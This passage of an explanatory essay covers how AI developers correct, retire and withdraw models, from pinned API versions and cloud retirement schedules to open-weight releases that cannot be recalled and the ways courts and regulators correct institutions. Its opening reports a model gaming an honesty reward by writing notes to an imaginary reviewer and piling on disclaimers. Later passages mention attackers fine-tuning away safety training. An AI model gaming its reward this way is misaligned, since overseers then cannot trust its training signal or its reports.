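The nine cases are a poor sample of how developers behave because all of them became public. A company can correct a fault without telling anyone, or know of a fault and leave it alone, and neither decision would appear in the table.

Anthropic has disclosed two examples of the first kind. In February 2026, it rolled back three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for repair. It described both corrections at the end of August, in a post about the July incidents. The public might never have learned of either correction if those incidents hadn't happened.

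Uncorrected faults are harder to find because a developer has little reason to publish them. Suppose two companies each discover 100 serious faults, of which 30 become public. Under pressure, each company corrects 27 of those 30. The first also quietly corrects 63 of its 70 hidden faults, while the second corrects 7 of its 70. Outsiders see both companies correct 90% of their public faults, but the first has corrected 90 faults in all and the second 34.

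Faults that harm non-customers probably stay hidden more often than other faults, because people like the tenants in the housing case may not know that a model caused the harm.

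## Retirement dates, pinned versions and divided control

A developer that decides to correct a hosted model still has to get the correction to the model's users. People who use the developer's own app receive the new version when the developer switches over. Businesses are harder to reach because many build the model into their own products through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Each request includes the name of a model, which the business chooses.

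### Aliases and pinned versions

Some model names are aliases that point to the newest version. OpenAI's "chat-latest", for example, points to the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI changed that model on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*, and recommends other names for products in regular use. A dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", points to one fixed version, and a customer who keeps using it has pinned that version.

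In the hypothetical housing case, an association that used an alias would have given tenants the wrong eviction deadline from the day of the March update, while one that had pinned the February version would have kept giving the right one. If the February version had been faulty and the March update had corrected it, the first association would have given the right deadline from the day of the update. The second would have kept giving the wrong one until someone changed the model name in its software or the developer retired the version.

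Pinning a model version gives a business customer a limited power of correction, because the customer can refuse an update that made the model worse, but it also lets the customer refuse one that made the model better for other people. When the customer is a landlord, the tenants have no part in either choice and probably don't know that the landlord made one.

Pinning a model version fixes its weights but not the software around them, so it would not have protected customers from the faults Anthropic traced in the summer of 2025. Microsoft promises that the weights of generally available models on its Foundry service stay fixed and that security patches do not affect their answers. Customers can check such a promise only by testing the model regularly.

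### A dated name that changed its meaning

On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kilpatrick (2025) told customers near the end of the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that the name of the 25 March version now pointed to the new one and that they did not need to do anything. Google had turned the name customers used to pin the March version into an alias for the May version.

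The change angered many software developers. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer who had requested the March version posted the technical record of the answer, which listed the May version. The answer had also used all 8,192 of its allowed tokens (pieces of text), apparently on the model's hidden reasoning. Another participant said requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes.

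Some participants defended Google, which had labelled the model a preview and warned that previews could change. Their opponents replied that a date in a model's name is pointless if it does not identify a version. They also called the redirection silent. Google did announce it, but on the same day, so customers had no time to prepare. One developer would have preferred the old name to stop working, because an outage is immediately obvious but a changed model can take hours to diagnose.

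Google could argue that the redirection delivered a correction to customers. According to Kilpatrick, the new version made fewer errors when it called outside software tools. Customers received that improvement without doing any work, along with anything that had become worse.

Google later redirected the May version's name too, to the general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a reply in the thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirms. A user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* wrote that the March version was still available on Google's business cloud, so Google may have treated those customers differently. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists 2 December 2025 as the shutdown date for both dated names. By then the March name had led to other models for almost seven months, so Google can officially retire a name long after it stops serving the version that the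 name describes.

Google has since redirected requests for models that it did not label as previews. It made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, Google announced that it was automatically sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Measuring the change between versions

Two years before the Gemini dispute, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) measured how much a model could change under one product name. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the less capable GPT-3.5 improved. The paper attributed part of the fall to GPT-4's weaker response to instructions to reason step by step. A different prompt might therefore have recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the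 result does not show that GPT-4 had become less capable in general.

The researchers could make this comparison because OpenAI still offered both dated versions. After Google redirected the March name, people who relied on it could no longer make such a comparison. According to the developers' complaint, the team behind Aider, a public coding benchmark, had miscalculated the cost of running the March version and could not rerun the test to correct its figures. The evidence that Gemini declined is weaker than the 2023 study's, because it consists mostly of users' accounts of their own applications, without a controlled test of both versions.

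Ordinary monitoring can miss such changes. news.baeke.info (2026), summarising Microsoft's advice on replacing models, warns that a new model can write longer summaries, leave fields out of structured data or call tools in a different order while the error rate stays the same. A housing association that watches only for crashes would not notice that a replacement model had changed the eviction deadline.

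### Who sets the end date

A pin works only until the provider retires the version. Developers retire old versions partly to free computing capacity for new ones, the reason Anthropic gives in *Model deprecations*. Cloud hosts serve many of the same models but set their own retirement schedules. The largest hosts are Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose AI model service is Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, and its *Model lifecycle* covers later ones.

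| Service | Notice before retirement | Automatic move to another model? | Example of an end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised ones; about 2 weeks for some previews | No; requests fail | GPT-5: 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic API | At least 60 days | No; requests fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30 November 2026 |
| Gemini API | Earliest possible dates, with the exact date to follow | Sometimes | Gemini 3.7 Flash: redirected on 8 October 2026 |
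| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Only for aliases | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | End date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Yes for standard deployments, unless the customer opts out; no for reserved capacity | GPT-5: 6 February 2027 |
| Amazon Bedrock | At least 6 months for older models; 6 months or 45 days for newer ones | No; requests fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 8 April 2027 |

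Google Cloud's entries describe its rules in May 2026, and the Foundry date for GPT-5 comes from the schedule that Microsoft published in June.

Customers with a standard deployment on Foundry can choose to be moved to a new version automatically whenever Microsoft names a new default, only when their current version retires, or never. The last setting prevents the model from changing without their notice, but their application stops working on the retirement date if they haven't switched by then.

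Customers who accept the automatic move may have had little chance to test the new model in the same type of deployment. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1, which it had not offered in standard deployments before. Customers could test replacements beforehand in another type of deployment that processes requests globally.

Providers do not always meet their own minimum notice periods. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o would end on 14 January 2027, which gives customers three months' notice instead of the six it promises for generally available models. OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it did not say that either applied here. AWS gave customers in London 34 days between the formal start of Claude 3 Sonnet's retirement and its end, although its general rule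 is six months.

Some large customers can also keep using a model after its scheduled shutdown date. OpenAI may sell them dedicated capacity for this, and AWS mentions private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer.

### One model, several end dates

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 from its own API on 5 August 2026, after 61 days' notice. AWS scheduled it to remain on Bedrock in three American regions until 8 January 2027, 156 days later. Anthropic lists Microsoft Foundry among the platforms that follow its own dates, but in June Microsoft's schedule listed 19 October for Opus 4.1, so customers could have found two different end dates for the model on Foundry.

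The gap was much longer for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic retired it in July 2025, but AWS scheduled it to run in London until 13 November 2026 and in Canada until 27 November, 16 months after Anthropic's own customers lost access.

Anthropic keeps some influence over the use of its models on Bedrock. AWS lets a developer raise the price of an older model in the last months before its retirement, which encourages customers to stop using it. But raising the price is a poor way to correct a dangerous fault, because the customers who value the model most will keep paying. For GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS has agreed to follow OpenAI's own retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. AWS's lifecycle rules for Opus 4.1 contain no such exception, though its contract with Anthropic may.

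GPT-4o had even more retirement dates. The protests described earlier concerned only its removal from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives a later date for custom GPTs, the specialised chatbots that organisations build inside ChatGPT. A forum post, *Deprecation notice*, relays an email from OpenAI with the date for several audio and search versions. Microsoft set its own dates for customers of Azure, the cloud platform that includes Foundry.

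| Scheduled end | Where GPT-4o was available |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT |
| 31 March 2026 | Azure standard deployments of the May and August 2024 versions |
| 3 April 2026 | Custom GPTs in business, enterprise and education workspaces |
| 23 July 2026 | Audio and search previews in OpenAI's API |
| 1 October 2026 | The November 2024 version on Azure |
| 14 January 2027 | The August and November 2024 versions in OpenAI's API |
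| 1 October 2027 | Versions that Azure customers have fine-tuned |

The first and last retirement dates are more than 19 months apart, and they apply to different versions of the model. The dated versions that stayed in the API came from 2024 and were older than the March 2025 version that campaigners wanted back. Someone who reads only that GPT-4o "remains available" cannot tell whether a fault found in ChatGPT is still present elsewhere.

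The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials considered GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable users hard to contain. If so, removing it from ChatGPT first made sense, because most of those users were there. A company could still have built and sold a companion chatbot using one of the API versions. Whether that chatbot would have been as harmful depends on how those older versions behave and on the filters and instructions the company adds.

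### How much faulty use remains

Separate schedules can make a correction reach some users later than others. Suppose a developer decides on day 0 to withdraw a faulty version. It can replace the version in its own app and behind its alias within a day, but it gives pinned customers the usual notice, and two cloud hosts withdraw it on later dates.

| Channel | Share of use | End of the faulty version |
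|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | 50% | Day 1 |
| API, alias | 15% | Day 1 |
| API, pinned version | 18% | Day 60 |
| Cloud host A | 10% | Day 120 |
| Cloud host B | 7% | Day 183 |

If nobody moves early and total use stays constant, the share that remains on day t is the sum of the shares of all channels that end after t:

R(t) = sum of wᵢ for every channel with Tᵢ > t

Here wᵢ is a channel's share of use and Tᵢ is its end date. After 7 days, 35% of the original use continues (18 + 10 + 7). That share falls to 17% after 90 days and 7% after 180 days.

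The harm depends on both the size of each share and how long it continues. Multiplying each share by the number of days it continues after the decision to withdraw, and adding the results, gives the equivalent of 36.3 days of full use. The app and the alias had 65% of the use but contribute less than one of those days. Cloud host B had only 7% of the use but contributes 12.8 days, over a third of the total. If the fault produced 100 wrong eviction deadlines a day at full use, tenants would receive about 3,600 more after the developer had decided to act.

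If half of the customers in each of the last three channels switch early, on day 30, the total falls to about 24 days. If an emergency withdrawal instead ends all remaining channels on day 7, the total falls to 3.1 days.

OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire a model faster for reasons such as safety, security or legal compliance. Their published lifecycle rules don't let a customer, let alone a tenant, require them to do so. These schedules would not cover copies that people have downloaded.

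### How dependence raises the cost

Notice periods exist because withdrawal harms customers who depend on a model. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are clear, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is expensive and slow.

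Suppose replacing the faulty housing model costs each association $20,000 in testing and staff time. If 10 associations use it, withdrawal costs them $200,000 in total. A year later, 300 associations use it, and withdrawal would cost $6 million. But 30 times as many tenants now receive the wrong deadline, so a legal-aid worker is far more likely to notice the pattern. Wider use has increased both the evidence for withdrawing the model and the cost of doing so. The developer bears some of that cost when customers cancel, which raises C in the incentive model.

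An organisation can depend on an AI model through several companies. *Action Required*, a notice on the customer forum of the software company Kore.ai, passes on Microsoft's end dates for GPT-4o. Customers could move to the last GPT-4o version without changing their prompts, which would postpone the problem until October 2026, or move to GPT-5 and change a setting in every prompt. An organisation at the end of such a chain may have had no contact with the model's developer.

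Businesses that have fine-tuned a model are more dependent still, because they cannot transfer that training to a different model. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions together with their base model. It is also closing self-service fine-tuning. On 6 January 2027, eight days before the dated versions of GPT-4o are retired, the last customers will lose the ability to train new versions. A business that has not trained a replacement by 6 January will have to rely on prompts or find another supplier.

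Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that remain easy to correct. Regular retirement of models may help, though providers do it mainly for other reasons. A business that must replace its model every 12 to 18 months has to keep a set of tests and staff who know how to switch, and both would be useful in an emergency. Retirement schedules therefore limit dependence on any one version. They do less to limit dependence on the provider, because the recommended replacement is usually the same company's next model, which may have the same fault as the old one.

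### Keeping the weights of retired models

A company can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also began interviewing models about their development and preferences before retiring them, as Hong describes in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*. Anthropic accepts that retirement takes models away from users who value them and from researchers who want to compare them over time, and that it may raise questions about safety and the models' welfare. The company hopes to make old models publicly available again but has set no date.

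Preserved weights could help with an audit years later. Suppose a tenant discovers in 2028 that she lost her home because a model, since retired, wrongly told her she had 28 days to respond. A saved conversation could prove what the model told her, but only testing the old version could show how often it gave other tenants the same wrong answer, and whether it did so however they worded the question.

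For a faithful test, the auditor would need the weights, and the developer would need to have kept records of the system prompt, filters and serving software. The housing association would have to supply its own instructions and any documents its software gave the model. The auditor would also have to repeat each question, because answers usually vary somewhat between attempts.

Developers that preserve a retired model can also roll back to it, as long as they have the computing capacity and compatible software to run it. This matters most when a fault takes a long time to appear, because they may have retired the last version without the fault by then.

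Anthropic decides who may test a retired Claude model and whether to put it back into service, and a promise to preserve the weights does not give anyone else access to them. The tenant's lawyer would have to ask the company or find a court that could order it to cooperate.

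## Open-weight release and the loss of withdrawal

A developer that keeps a retired model on its own servers can still decide who uses it. Once a developer has published the weights, it can train a better version, but it can't make anyone switch to that version or stop using the old one.

OpenAI accepted the loss of withdrawal when it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Its model card, which describes the models and their risks, warned that determined attackers could train them to ignore their safety rules, and that OpenAI would then have no way "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". OpenAI also has no gpt-oss service to switch off, because it does not offer the models in ChatGPT or through its API. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes the options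 of monitoring users, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model as "lost permanently" once any open-weight model is released.

### From one upload to many copies

Developers usually publish weights on a hosting site. The main one, Hugging Face, has more than 18 million registered developers and holds millions of models, datasets and applications (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*).

People who have the files can mirror them by uploading them again under another account or on another site. A hosting site can search for exact copies by comparing hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents. But changing a single number in a file changes its hash, so the search misses slightly altered copies.

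Users compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits each, which changes the whole file. Microsoft's language model WizardLM-2 8x22B has 141 billion weights, which fill 282 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about 71 at 4 bits and about 35 at 2 bits. Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, but the smaller file runs on cheaper machines. The Hugging Face page *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF*, which another user set up, offers versions from 2 to 8 bits.

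Other people fine-tune the model for their own purposes and publish the results. Microsoft's researchers had themselves made WizardLM-2 8x22B by fine-tuning an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. A fine-tuned version may keep the original model's fault or lose it in the further training, and nobody can tell which without testing that version.

Finally, a developer or regulator can find the commercial hosts that run the model, because hosts advertise the models they serve. But a company or hobbyist who runs a copy on private machines does not have to tell anyone.

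The table lists what each party can still do at each stage, where law and contract allow it.

| Stage | Developer | Hosting site | Cloud host | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Delay or cancel the release; choose the licence | Reject the upload | Decline to offer the model | Require tests or approval first |
| Mirroring | Delete its own page; stop updates; ask others to remove copies | Take down pages; block exact copies | Stop serving the model | Order sites and hosts in its jurisdiction to remove it |
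| Compression | Ask others to remove copies | Remove copies it recognises, mostly by name | Stop serving compressed versions | Issue the same orders for more pages |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Publish a repaired parent; sue over breaches of the licence | Review descendants one by one | Test or drop descendants one by one | Act against descendants that cause harm |
| Private hosting | Publish warnings and repairs | Nothing | Cut off customers who rent its machines, if it learns what they run | Prosecute harmful use; seize copies from known holders |

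Licences differ in how much control they leave the developer. Apache 2.0, which covers both gpt-oss and WizardLM-2 8x22B, lets anyone modify and redistribute the files, and its copyright permission is irrevocable. The stricter licence of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, forbids a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to keep those restrictions. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, which is close to a contractual recall. To enforce that duty, the developer would have to find users who ignored it and sue them in a court with jurisdiction over them.

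### Two withdrawals that left copies online

Microsoft researchers published two WizardLM-2 models on 15 April 2024, and Microsoft removed them within hours. In a post on Hugging Face, the team apologised for missing compulsory toxicity testing, which checks for abusive or otherwise harmful output, and promised to complete it quickly and release the models again. Microsoft's rules also required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to a press report relayed in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The board could therefore have stopped the release, but the files went out before it could act.

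Several people had copied the models before Microsoft removed them. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* found re-uploads on GitHub and Hugging Face the following week. The commercial host OctoAI kept serving the larger model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", which a search for "WizardLM" would have missed. In May 2026, two years later, another host still listed the model on its page *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (Featherless, 2024). In July, the Hugging Face page for one user's re-upload, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

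The team had also promised to release a third version, with 70 billion weights, in the following days. Microsoft could still hold this one back because the team had not yet uploaded it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a more serious fault in its training data. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a large index of online images, compiled by the nonprofit LAION and used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators, contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION immediately withdrew the index, and eight months later it published a version with more than 2,000 links removed. The new version could help developers of future models, but it did not change the models they had already trained. David Thiel, who wrote the report, therefore called for the withdrawal of "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training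 source, researchers say*.

The New York company Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion 1.5 page on 29 August 2024. Days earlier, a researcher had asked the company why the model was still public, but Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. The model remained easy to find. In November 2025, a mirror on Hugging Face run by a one-member account showed 2.36 million downloads. In August 2026, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the Hugging Face page for another mirror, disclaimed any connection with Runway but kept the original licence and its list of forbidden uses.

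Download figures do not show how many people used the models, because they count file requests and automated software may request the same file many times. Neither company ended access to its model by removing the original page. The removals may have reduced use somewhat, but nobody knows how popular those pages would have remained.

### What recall can mean for a downloaded file

When a carmaker recalls a car, it can trace the owners through registration records, and they usually want the fault fixed. A developer often does not know who has downloaded its model, and some of those people may want to keep the fault. A recall of a downloaded model can consist of a public warning, a request to delete the file, a repaired version, and the removal of copies from hosting sites and commercial hosts.

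These measures work fairly well against unintended errors but badly against misuse. If the hypothetical housing model had open weights, most associations would presumably install a repaired version once they heard about the wrong eviction deadline. But someone who generates abusive images has no reason to give up the model that makes them.

The European Commission can order a developer to recall a general-purpose AI model, but the developer cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 limited its shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

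States can also act against services that people build with a model. ABC News reported that San Francisco's city attorney sued in August 2024 to shut down a group of websites that let users create fake nude images of women and girls. Closing such a website stops people from using the model behind it if they lack the skill or equipment to run it themselves, though it does not remove the model.

### The power of the hosting site

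Hugging Face has more practical power over published copies of open-weight models than most developers do, because so many people look for models there. It used that power cautiously in an earlier dispute over a Runway page, recorded in the public discussion *Legal issue(s)*. After a takedown request, Hugging Face marked the page as possibly subject to a rights dispute between Runway and Stability AI, another company involved with Stable Diffusion. It reserved the right to disable the page and asked both companies to explain themselves in public, but waited for a formal legal request before going further.

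In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Taha (2026) reported in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem", according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026).

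The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports Nvidia's warning that government restrictions on open-source AI and on models from China could hurt the business. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, so it has a financial reason to keep popular ones available. But it would lose more than a small company would from a scandal over a harmful model, and regulators can reach it easily. Huang's promise of openness doesn't settle whose complaint would persuade Hugging Face to remove such a model.

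### The value of learning first

In the 1970s, economists explained why an irreversible decision needs a stronger justification than a reversible one. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. Preserving the area leaves people the option to develop it later, once they know more, whereas development cannot be undone. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

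The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose a developer can publish a model now, or host it for a year and then decide. If the model is safe, publishing it brings society $10 million more per year than hosting it. If it has a dangerous fault, publishing it does $30 million more harm per year. The chance of a fault is 20%, a year of hosted use will reveal it, and only the next two years count. In millions of dollars, the expected values are:

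publish now = 0.8 × (10 + 10) − 0.2 × (30 + 30) = 4

host first = 0.8 × 10 = 8

A developer that compared publishing now with never publishing would publish, because publishing now is worth an expected $4 million and never publishing is worth nothing. But hosting the model first is worth an expected $8 million. Compared with hosting first, publishing now gains an expected $2 million in the first year (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) but loses an expected $6 million in the second (0.2 × 30), because the developer cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be faulty. That $6 million is the option value, the value to the developer of being able to act on what it learns in the first year. If the developer could withdraw every published copy, it could publish now and still avoid the second year's harm, for an expected total of $10 million.

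With p for the chance of a fault, b for the yearly benefit of a safe model and h for the yearly harm of a faulty one, publishing now is better when

p < b ÷ (b + 2h)

In the example, this threshold is 10 ÷ 70, or about 14%. Publication can also be the better option for other reasons, as the table shows (in millions of dollars).

| Situation | Publish now | Host first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
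| Starting case | 4 | 8 | Host first |
| The chance of a fault is only 10% | 12 | 9 | Publish now |
| A year of hosting reveals nothing | 4 | 2 | Publish now |
| A similar open-weight model is already out, so publication adds only 10 of harm a year | 12 | 8 | Publish now |
| The first year's benefit is 16, for instance because of an urgent defensive use | 8.8 | 8 | Publish now |

Option value therefore does not justify waiting indefinitely. A developer that delays publication should be able to say what it expects to learn and by when.

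### Precautions before publication

Hosted use can reveal errors such as the wrong eviction deadline, but not what people could do with the model once they can retrain it. OpenAI studied that danger by fine-tuning copies of the larger gpt-oss model for harmful purposes, to estimate how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR, had recommended changes to its testing. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of 17 recommendations and gave reasons for not adopting the others. METR believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six that it considered highly urgent. The reviewers gave OpenAI better information before an irreversible decision, but OpenAI chose which advice to follow.

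Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Training a finished model to refuse harmful requests leaves the knowledge in the weights, and AISI warns that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. If the model never learned the material, someone would have to teach it to the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. The models strongly resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

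Filtering requires the developer to foresee which knowledge will be dangerous and separate it from useful knowledge. This is difficult for hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write and repair software. Filtering also would not have prevented the wrong eviction deadline, since a housing model has to learn about evictions.

### How long withdrawal can deny a capability

The developer of a closed model can still withdraw it, but other developers may soon publish an open-weight model with similar abilities. The research organisation Epoch AI measured this lag for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when no model was significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be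 strictly higher than that of the best model on the earlier date.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for public ones. Leading closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased.

AISI studied only hacking skills. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These results put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

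The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI did not try to maximise the performance of the open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their figures do not show that the lag has grown.

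These estimates limit what withdrawal can achieve. If open-weight models lag by L months and a developer withdraws a closed model t months after release, the withdrawal denies its capability to the public for about

L − t months, or not at all if t is larger than L

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after three months and withdraws the model would gain one month if the lag is four months, or four months if it is seven. After eight months, withdrawal would be too late on either estimate.

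The formula applies to abilities that many developers want their models to have, such as programming, but not to most faults. Rival developers are not trying to reproduce the wrong eviction deadline, so withdrawing the faulty housing model could stop that error no matter how good open-weight models become.

A few months' delay can still be valuable because it gives defenders time to secure their systems before attackers get similar tools. AISI calls this preparation time. But defenders need to move quickly. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes.

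### The case for weights that nobody can withdraw

The permanence of open weights also protects users from developers' decisions to change or retire models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with 15 days' notice, and Google redirected a dated model name on the day it announced the change. AISI considers it a benefit that providers cannot change or retire open-weight models already in use. A researcher can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. A hospital can also run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to another company.

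The permanence of an open-weight release also limits governments. A state that can order a company to suspend a dangerous model can also order it to suspend one that helps journalists or political opponents. People who already run their own copies depend on neither the company nor the government's restraint. If states and developers sometimes withdraw models for bad reasons, keeping every model under their control also risks irreversible harm.

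Open weights also let outsiders help correct a model. A few days after Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, OctoAI had the company Vijil test the larger model with 9,900 prompts. On a scale where higher means less toxic, WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, against 89.46 for the Mistral model it was based on. OctoAI had an interest in a good result because it was selling access to the model, and the test was not the one Microsoft required. But outsiders could check a model that its developer had taken offline, and anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test.

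In the housing case, the legal-aid worker could ask an expert to query the exact version thousands of times without the developer's permission. An association could fine-tune its copy to give the right deadline instead of waiting until the autumn. Open release spreads technical correctability from one company to everyone with a copy and the necessary skills. It does not provide social correctability, because the tenants still could not make the association fix its copy.

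Defenders of open weights also cite security benefits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital needs much longer to adapt.

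The case for open weights is strongest when the people who run a model are also harmed by its faults, since they have both the means and a reason to fix it. It is weaker when the harm falls on others. Anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 can try to stop it from producing abusive images, but the children in such images depend on everyone who has a copy doing so.

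## How courts, elections and regulators correct institutions

People harmed by a public agency can turn to courts, elections and regulators even if the agency refuses to change, though many wait years for a correction and some never receive one. When the harm comes from someone else's copy of an open-weight model, the person harmed depends on whoever holds that copy to fix it.

### What each channel requires

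| | Courts | Elections | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | A person or group whose legal rights or interests are at stake | The law sets the date, or a government or parliament calls a vote | The regulator, often after a complaint |
| What they must show | That the institution broke the law or owes compensation | Nothing | A breach of the rules the regulator enforces |
| Who decides | Judges, sometimes a jury | Voters | Officials |
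| What the result binds | The parties, and other courts if the ruling sets a precedent | Who holds office, but not what they do there | The company or agency that receives the order |
| How to challenge it | Appeal to a higher court before a deadline | A dispute over the count; otherwise the next election | Appeal to a tribunal or court |

A court usually can't strike down a policy just because it is unwise. When someone challenges an agency's decision, judges ask whether the law allowed it. If it did not, they can cancel the decision and send the matter back to the agency, which may reach the same result by a lawful route. Judges also can't act until someone sues, so an agency can keep up an unlawful practice for years if the people it affects cannot afford to go to court, or if it gives in to each claimant before a judge can rule.

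Voters can remove a government without bringing a legal claim, proving wrongdoing or agreeing on what the government did wrong. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political theory should worry less about who ought to rule and more about how citizens can limit the damage that bad or incompetent rulers do. He valued democracy because it lets citizens remove a government without bloodshed. But a voter who wants to change one programme still has to choose between whole governments.

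Regulators can act between elections and without a lawsuit, if they find out about the fault. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways the US Congress finds out about faults in the agencies it supervises. In "police patrols", legislators look for violations themselves by examining a sample of an agency's work. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups ways to find and report violations, such as access to records and a right to sue. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which take less of their time and direct it to problems that somebody cares about. Regulators face the same choice between inspections and complaints. Complaints are of little use when people don't know they have been harmed, like the tenants who trust the wrong eviction deadline.

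A regulator may also come to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a few companies with large stakes organise more easily than many people with small ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $20 million each and save ten million people $15 each. The rule would save more than it costs, $150 million against $100 million, but each company can afford lobbyists to oppose it, while hardly anyone would spend a day defending it for $15. Stigler's theory is less able to explain why legislatures sometimes impose rules that a whole industry has fought.

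### How Robodebt lasted four years

Australia's Robodebt scheme eventually went through the courts, an election and a public inquiry. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used an automated system to find people it had supposedly overpaid in social security, and demanded the money back. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

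Suppose a student earned nothing for half a year while on benefits, then left them for a job that paid $26,000 over the next 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, her income is $1,000 a fortnight. Although she reported everything correctly, she appears to have failed to report $13,000 while on benefits. If she could not explain the difference, the department recorded a debt.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, a Federal Court judgment on compensation. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by deducting money from later benefits and taking tax refunds.

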